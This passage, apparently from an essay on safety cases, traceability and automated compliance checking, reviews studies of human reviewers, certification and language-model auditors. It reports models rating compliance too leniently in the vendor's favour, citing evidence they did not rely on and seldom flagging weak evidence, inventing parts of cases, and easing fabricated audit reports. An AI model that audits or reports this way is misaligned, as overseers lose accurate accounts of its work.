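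The most common fallacy was using evidence that didn't bear on the claim. For example, the conclusion of one diagram was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting reasons was about validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified. A specification shows what the training will cover, but not whether it will work, so these reasons were related to the conclusion but didn't support it.

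Another fallacy, which both reviewers noticed, was assuming that a whole is safe because its parts are. An argument about European airspace covered each region separately but left out what might go wrong when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to the next.

The reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, partly because one safety case contained the same bad inference many times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while Reviewer A marked a few and ignored the rest. But removing that whole category doesn't improve the agreement, because both reviewers found only 4 of the remaining 29.

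By a rough calculation, the two reviewers together may have missed about half of the fallacies outside that category. A found 22, and B found 4 of those, or 18 per cent. If B found the same share of all the fallacies, B's total of 11 implies that there were about 60. This assumes that the reviewers searched independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot, which is unlikely. If they tended to look for different things, the true total would be lower. Still, a safety case that satisfies one careful reader could easily contain faults that another would notice.

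Almost all the fallacies were in the diagrams, but this doesn't show that diagrams encourage bad reasoning. The waste-store case may have been better, as both reviewers thought, or faults may be easier to see in a diagram. Greenwell and colleagues chose three cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and such a small, selected sample can't show how common fallacies are in general. They also examined only the arguments, not whether the systems were safe.

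They used the results to build a checklist of 33 fallacies, such as relying on too small a sample. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, have since classified reasons for doubt in real safety cases. Such lists may help reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss, but that would need to be tested separately.

### What practitioners say

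In a survey of 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 industries, respondents most often used test and verification results, requirements and design specifications as evidence of safety. They structured that evidence in text more often than in diagrams, and many relied on checklists and expert judgement to assess it. They mostly checked by hand whether evidence was complete and what a change in the system would affect. Industry had adopted few of the techniques that researchers had spent most effort on.

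The finding about changes is worrying because manual checks are easy to postpone. If the triage vendor retrains its assistant every three months, someone has to decide each time which test results still apply. The survey covered what practitioners did but didn't measure how many outdated results they overlooked. People who care about managing evidence may also have been more willing to answer, in which case ordinary practice is worse than the survey suggests.

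*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. They generally found safety cases useful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues in other fields, but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews can identify benefits that researchers hadn't considered, but are too few to show how many engineers experience them.

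Wilkinson relied on similar evidence. He quoted a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before, which is a plausible reason for a safety case to help. But the review's title refers to "perceived" benefits, and a company that has spent millions on a safety case has a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

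### Experiments on people who read the documents

An experiment can avoid this problem by having people look for faults that researchers have planted. In the mailing-list thread, the safety researcher Andrew Rae suggested that such experiments could test whether writing out the argument helps reviewers find weaknesses or makes them miss more, and whether reviewers find fewer faults if they have been led to expect a safe system. Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial in which students and engineers would look for bad arguments with or without the checklist of fallacies, but their 2006 paper has no results from it. In 2021, Habli and colleagues still named the lack of controlled studies as an obstacle to judging safety cases.

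A pilot experiment tested a related skill by asking 15 undergraduates to identify what a safety standard required, using either its text or diagrams of its content. The diagrams improved the students' effectiveness by only 2 per cent and reduced their efficiency by 24 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of navigating the diagrams, the improvement in effectiveness rose to 15 per cent. The diagrams represented a standard, not a safety argument, and with so few students, chance could explain differences of this size.

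Larger experiments, with 69 and 83 participants, compared tables and diagrams of computer-security risks. People who worked from tables did better on simple questions and sometimes on harder ones, so a vendor that prefers a table has some evidence for that choice. But these participants had to extract information that was in the table or diagram, whereas a reviewer of a safety case often has to notice what is missing.

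The evidence for trace links is more encouraging. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) asked 71 people to carry out real maintenance tasks on two software projects. Participants had links between requirements and code for only half of the tasks. With the links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions.

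These large effects support the claim that tracing helps readers find relevant material, since the links led people to the code they needed to change. Judging whether that material supports a safety claim is a different task. Links between the triage brochure and its test report would help a hospital find the report quickly, but a doctor would still have to notice that the patients were too young.

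Six outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's AI safety case and found the exercise partly useful. But nobody knew beforehand how many faults the document contained, so it's impossible to tell from their experience what share of the faults the method helps reviewers find.

### Do certified organisations perform better?

Researchers have studied certification with much larger samples, because companies in many industries can obtain the same certificate. The main difficulty in these studies is selection, because better organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate.

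Certified companies can have fewer accidents than uncertified ones even if certification prevents none. Suppose that 100 careful companies have two accidents a year each, 100 careless ones have six, and certification doesn't change either rate. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones get certified, certified companies will average 2.8 accidents a year and uncertified ones 5.2. A buyer would still be right to prefer a certified company, because it is more likely to be careful.

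*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) dealt with selection by matching companies that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The sample contained nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and workforces grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, a company might seek a certificate because it has just won a large customer, and it would then grow even if the certificate had no effect.

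*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) uses US government injury records to examine workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, which set requirements for managing workers' safety. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, but certification was also followed by a fall of about 20 per cent in injuries and illnesses relative to comparable workplaces. This is some of the best evidence that a management-system standard can improve safety itself. However, it concerns workers' injuries, which are common enough to count, and Wilkinson points out that injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of major disasters.

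The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals accredited by private organisations with hospitals inspected by state agencies, using data on more than four million patients at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at state-inspected ones, a difference that was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. After surgery, the rate was 2.4 per cent in both groups. The study suggests that private accreditation has little benefit beyond that of a state inspection. It does not suggest that inspection is useless, since every hospital had been inspected in some way.

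The workplace study is a reason to give an AI vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate some credit. But workplaces had clear injury counts to compare. An AI vendor may not know how many emergencies its assistant has missed, so neither the vendor nor its certifier can easily tell whether the management system is improving anything.

### What better studies could establish

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software. One group of engineers would write a safety case in GSN, another would keep a detailed hazard log, and a third would produce the documents the usual aviation standard requires. The researchers would record how well the engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident, and then count software-related safety events over five years.

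Counting events would take a very large study. Suppose each project has one such event every five years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. Over five years, 20 projects without safety cases would have about 20 events, and 20 projects with them would have about 10. Researchers would have less than an even chance of getting a statistically significant result, even though the benefit was large. Catastrophes are far rarer, so researchers could learn almost nothing about them from a study of this size. Companies are also unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results.

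Experiments with reviewers would be cheaper. Researchers could plant a fault in the triage assistant's safety case, such as test data from patients younger than the hospital's, and give some reviewers a diagram and others the same argument in prose. They would also need sound versions of the case, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted fault. If each reviewer were tested on one fault, and diagrams raised the share who found it from 50 to 80 per cent, about 40 reviewers in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting an increase from 50 to 60 per cent would require nearly 400 in each group. The experiment would test whether diagrams help reviewers find that kind of fault, but not whether companies correct the faults or have fewer accidents.

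Habli and colleagues think observational case studies are the most practical option. A researcher could sit with engineers while they write a safety case and record each time the work leads them to change the design. Such a study could show how safety cases help, when they do, which accident counts and reviewer experiments wouldn't show. A study of one or two companies couldn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

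The results may also depend on the technology. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument would add very little for an aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but might prevent accidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They add that too much formality could make things worse with the steering software by hiding doubts that are hard to put into symbols.

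## Tests of software that builds and checks the links

Software can do some of the work of linking requirements to evidence. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff preparing for a security audit used to collect screenshots and settings by hand, which typically took more than 100 hours per audit. With newer tools, someone writes each requirement in a common format, a program collects the evidence, and a fixed rule or a language model checks whether the evidence meets the requirement.

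AI Trust OS is a design for such a system. Programs with temporary, read-only access check how a company has configured its software, and others search activity logs for AI systems that nobody has registered. A language model then turns the checks that the company passed into a report for its board, though the board would also need a list of the failed checks. The programs read settings, not the content that passes through a system, so they could confirm that the triage vendor keeps logs, but not that its assistant recognises heart attacks.

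### One requirement in AspisAI

*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to make the decision. It encodes 26 requirements from the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the British Cyber Essentials scheme and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The entry for each requirement records the source clause, its aim and the evidence expected.

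For example, AspisAI links the ISO/IEC 27001 control on secure authentication to a rule with three conditions: the company has approved an access policy, it has switched on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and that authentication has at least 90 per cent coverage. In the worked example, a company submits its policy, a configuration report and a sample of its access log. The coverage is 95 per cent and the other two conditions hold, so the result is "compliant". If only some conditions held, the result would be "partial", with a list of those that failed. A missing value counts as a failure.

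The same result also counts towards one requirement in the NIST framework and one in Cyber Essentials, so the company submits its evidence only once. This is sound only if the rule fully covers all three requirements. If one of them required multi-factor authentication for every account, 95 per cent would fall short, but AspisAI would still record compliance.

### What eleven planned cases can show

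AspisAI grouped 23 of the 26 requirements (88.5 per cent) with at least one requirement from another standard. Requirements in the same group may not be equivalent.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tested the rules on an invented electricity company, for which they wrote evidence with three deliberate gaps. In one, encryption covered 85 per cent of the data, but the rule required 95. AspisAI gave the expected answer in all 11 evaluations and found all three gaps.

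This shows that the program applies its rules as intended. It provides little evidence on whether the rules capture the standards because, as the paper acknowledges, the same author wrote the rules, the evidence and the correct answers. The test also had only 11 cases. Even if they had been a random sample of real ones, a program that was right only 76 per cent of the time would get them all right in about one in twenty tries. Tests with planted gaps can also cover only the kinds of gap that people have already thought of.

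Comparisons with outside material are more informative. Four of seven mappings exactly matched NIST's published mappings, and the other three pointed to neighbouring controls in the same family. AspisAI also processed the results of an automated security scan of Prometheus, an open-source program. It found 8 of 10 controls in order and flagged unresolved vulnerabilities in components and unsigned releases as problems.

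When Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tried to trick the program, it accepted values that a vendor had declared without proof. A vendor could therefore enter "95" for its coverage and pass, so a "compliant" result means only that someone entered the required values.

### Language models compared with legal experts

Many legal requirements can't be reduced to a few numbers. For example, no simple threshold settles whether a nurse can properly oversee the triage assistant. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the two methods in *Code-as-Auditor*. They translate a regulation into a coded checklist and have a language model answer questions about the evidence for each item.

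In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how closely language models' judgements match those of people with legal training. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, some of which broke a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts (students, graduates or qualified lawyers) rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Ten language models then did the same.

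Agreement with the experts' median rating ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini's rating was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. But o3 mini rated 54.2 per cent of the excerpts above the median and only 1.7 per cent below it. A hospital should worry more about a checker that is too lenient than one that is too strict, because a lenient checker's mistakes mostly favour the vendor. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall.

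The experts agreed only moderately. For example, they scored one excerpt about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches their median therefore reproduces a typical legal opinion, which may be wrong. The experts and models also judged descriptions of systems that didn't exist, so the test can't show whether a model would notice that a real vendor's description was false. Newer models may do better.

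In a more recent test of citations, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the AI Act and listed the articles that a good answer should cite. Their consultancy, regenold, compared five specialised assistants with three general-purpose systems. Only two of the five consistently beat the general-purpose systems.

One of the general systems was GPT-5.5 with a tool that retrieved passages of the Act. In the simpler version of the test, it met 95.4 per cent of the criteria for correct answers and cited 98.5 per cent of the expected articles. It did less well at finding the right paragraph (90.5 per cent), a figure that ranged from 53.6 to 95.7 per cent across all eight systems. GPT-5.5 also cited many unneeded articles, scoring 53.2 out of 100 for avoiding surplus references. A system that added one surplus reference for every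 expected one would score 50.

Some of the marking is debatable. Systems most often failed the question of whether software that only organises information for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The expected answer was a clear no, and "not necessarily" was marked wrong. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. "Not necessarily" has a basis in the law, because the Act still treats such software as high-risk if it profiles people.

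### Real citations to the wrong evidence

Invented sources are the best-known citation error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that checking whether a source exists is not enough, because a real source may not justify the claim it is cited for. A blog post, for example, can't justify the same legal conclusion as a binding statute.

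Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested for this problem by having a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. With each passage, the model received notes on what had happened inside another model that processed the passage, and it was told to cite a note only if it directly supported a finding. In one version of the test, Yoo swapped in the notes for a different passage.

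Reports written with the right notes contained 10.13 citations on average, compared with 9.65 for those written with the wrong notes. Human reviewers judged 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong notes to be largely correct about the policy but seriously flawed in their use of evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The model could work out most of the answer from the passage itself and then add citations it had not used to reach it.

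A small model (Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters) wrote the reports, and notes on a model's inner workings are harder to interpret than a test report. A stronger model might notice the swap. But a check that only counted citations or confirmed that they existed would have passed nearly all these reports.

### Recovering links that nobody recorded

Language models can also search for links that engineers never wrote down. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, gave GPT-5 a requirement and all the code of a software project, and asked which files implement the requirement. They used three projects for which people had already recorded the correct links. One was a healthcare program with 286 true links among 29,606 possible pairs:

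| Method | True links found | True links missed | Wrong links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for similar text, then GPT-5 judges each result | 137 | 149 | 304 |
| GPT-5 reads all the code and prefers extra links to missed ones | 245 | 41 | 1,874 |
| Two GPT-5 agents argue for and against links, and another decides | 227 | 59 | 1,286 |

The text search missed many links because requirements and code often use different words. In a tourism program, it found only two of the six files behind a feature for leaving feedback. Reading all the code solved much of this problem but produced many false links. Across the three projects, GPT-5 found 80.9 per cent of the true links on average, but only 17.8 per cent of its proposals were right. With the debate, the first figure fell to 71.0 per cent and the second rose to 24.5 per cent.

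At one minute each, an engineer could check all 2,119 proposals in the second row in about 35 hours, compared with 493 hours for all possible pairs. But if a company filed the proposals unchecked, almost nine in ten of its links would be wrong.

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.5 on an easier task, finding the five discussion messages most relevant to a goal or issue in the Rust programming language project. Between 64 and 91 per cent of its choices were valid, depending on the task and the prompt. GPT-5.5 also explained each link, and people rated the explanations at about 4 out of 5, but only for links they had already accepted. The ratings therefore don't show how convincing the explanations for wrong links were, which matters more to a reviewer in a hurry.

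### Drafting and reviewing safety cases

Language models can also write safety cases. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of them on assurance cases. Nine of the 14 relied mainly on prompts, and only two on retrieving information from stored documents. A model that hasn't been given the triage vendor's test log can still write "test report" in the evidence box, but it has no basis for describing what the report contains.

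The review found that models across safety engineering quickly produced useful drafts but missed rare hazards and made unsupported claims. Few studies dealt with later changes to a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reports that models can draft the structure of a safety case but struggle to provide accurate, traceable evidence without human review.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review existing assurance cases instead. DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out that the case for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers offered no evidence for its claim to prevent overdoses. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as parts of a case that didn't exist. Their scores for the same case agreed about as often as chance would predict. These were older models, and one of the paper's authors rated all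 960 reviews.

Such reviews are hard to measure against a correct answer because human reviewers also disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes low agreement between two safety experts who rated model-written reasons for doubt.

Disagreement between models can at least show people which items are difficult. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) used several models to audit scripts that build and test software, and used GPT-5 to settle disputed items. People checked 79 of its decisions, and 87 per cent matched expert judgement. Another 424 cases, or 43 per cent, still needed manual verification.

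### Safety cases that update themselves

A safety case can become outdated as soon as engineers change the system. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Zhao proposes storing every safety result as a record that software can read. The record contains the property, the measurement, the test conditions, a link to the log and a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the tested file changes.

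When engineers change a component, the software follows the recorded dependencies, rechecks everything built on that component and keeps the stored results for the rest. It can also act on monitoring after release. In Zhao's example, the share of a chatbot's answers with factual errors rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The software alerts the engineers because the rate is above the 3 per cent limit, and restores the previous version because the rate is also above 4 per cent.

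Software sometimes rechecks a claim by calculation, without a new test. The same chatbot uses 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate, and its developers add 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate. The software calculates a weighted average of 92 per cent and records that as the new result. But if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the material behind the answers is only 87.5 per cent accurate.

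If the triage vendor retrained its assistant, such a system could rerun the test on 3,000 past emergencies overnight. Updating the other evidence would be harder. Doctors would still have to reread patient files to check the labels on any new records, the hospital would have to supply recent data to show that its patients still resembled those in the test, and someone would have to find out whether nurses were still rechecking waiting patients carefully. Zhao accepts that some judgements need an expert's signature. The software can block a release until the expert signs, but it can't check whether the expert read the file.

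Some important changes would not trigger a recheck. For example, an epidemic could bring in different patients without changing any of the vendor's files. Monitoring might reveal the problem, but slowly. A hospital with 20 emergencies a day needs 50 days to see 1,000. If the miss rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the hospital would expect two misses in that time instead of one, and would learn of them only if somebody followed up with the patients.

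Zhao's chatbot is a single illustrative example. It shows how the parts fit together, but not how much sooner a real company would notice outdated evidence.

### Cheaper checks and cheaper links

Software that checks the links would probably still help a lot, because engineers often postpone updating links by hand. It can flag a missing report or a test of the wrong version on the day the problem arises, rather than at the next audit.

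Companies can now produce plausible links faster than anyone can check them, and a checker's approval becomes less reliable if more of the links it receives are unsound. Suppose a checker accepts 95 per cent of sound links and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If engineers write 100 links and 90 are sound, about 2 per cent of the accepted links will be unsound. If a model instead proposes 1,000 links and 17.8 per cent are sound, as in the tests with GPT-5, the same checker will accept about 169 sound links and 164 unsound ones, so almost half of the links it accepts will be unsound.

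Language models also make fabrication easier. The unproven allegations against Delve concern hundreds of nearly identical reports. A language model could word each report differently, which would make the pattern harder to spot.

A hospital could use Yoo's method to test a checker before relying on it, by replacing the triage vendor's test log with one from a different product and running the check again. If the checker still reported that the evidence supported the claim, the hospital would have very little reason to trust its approval of the real log.
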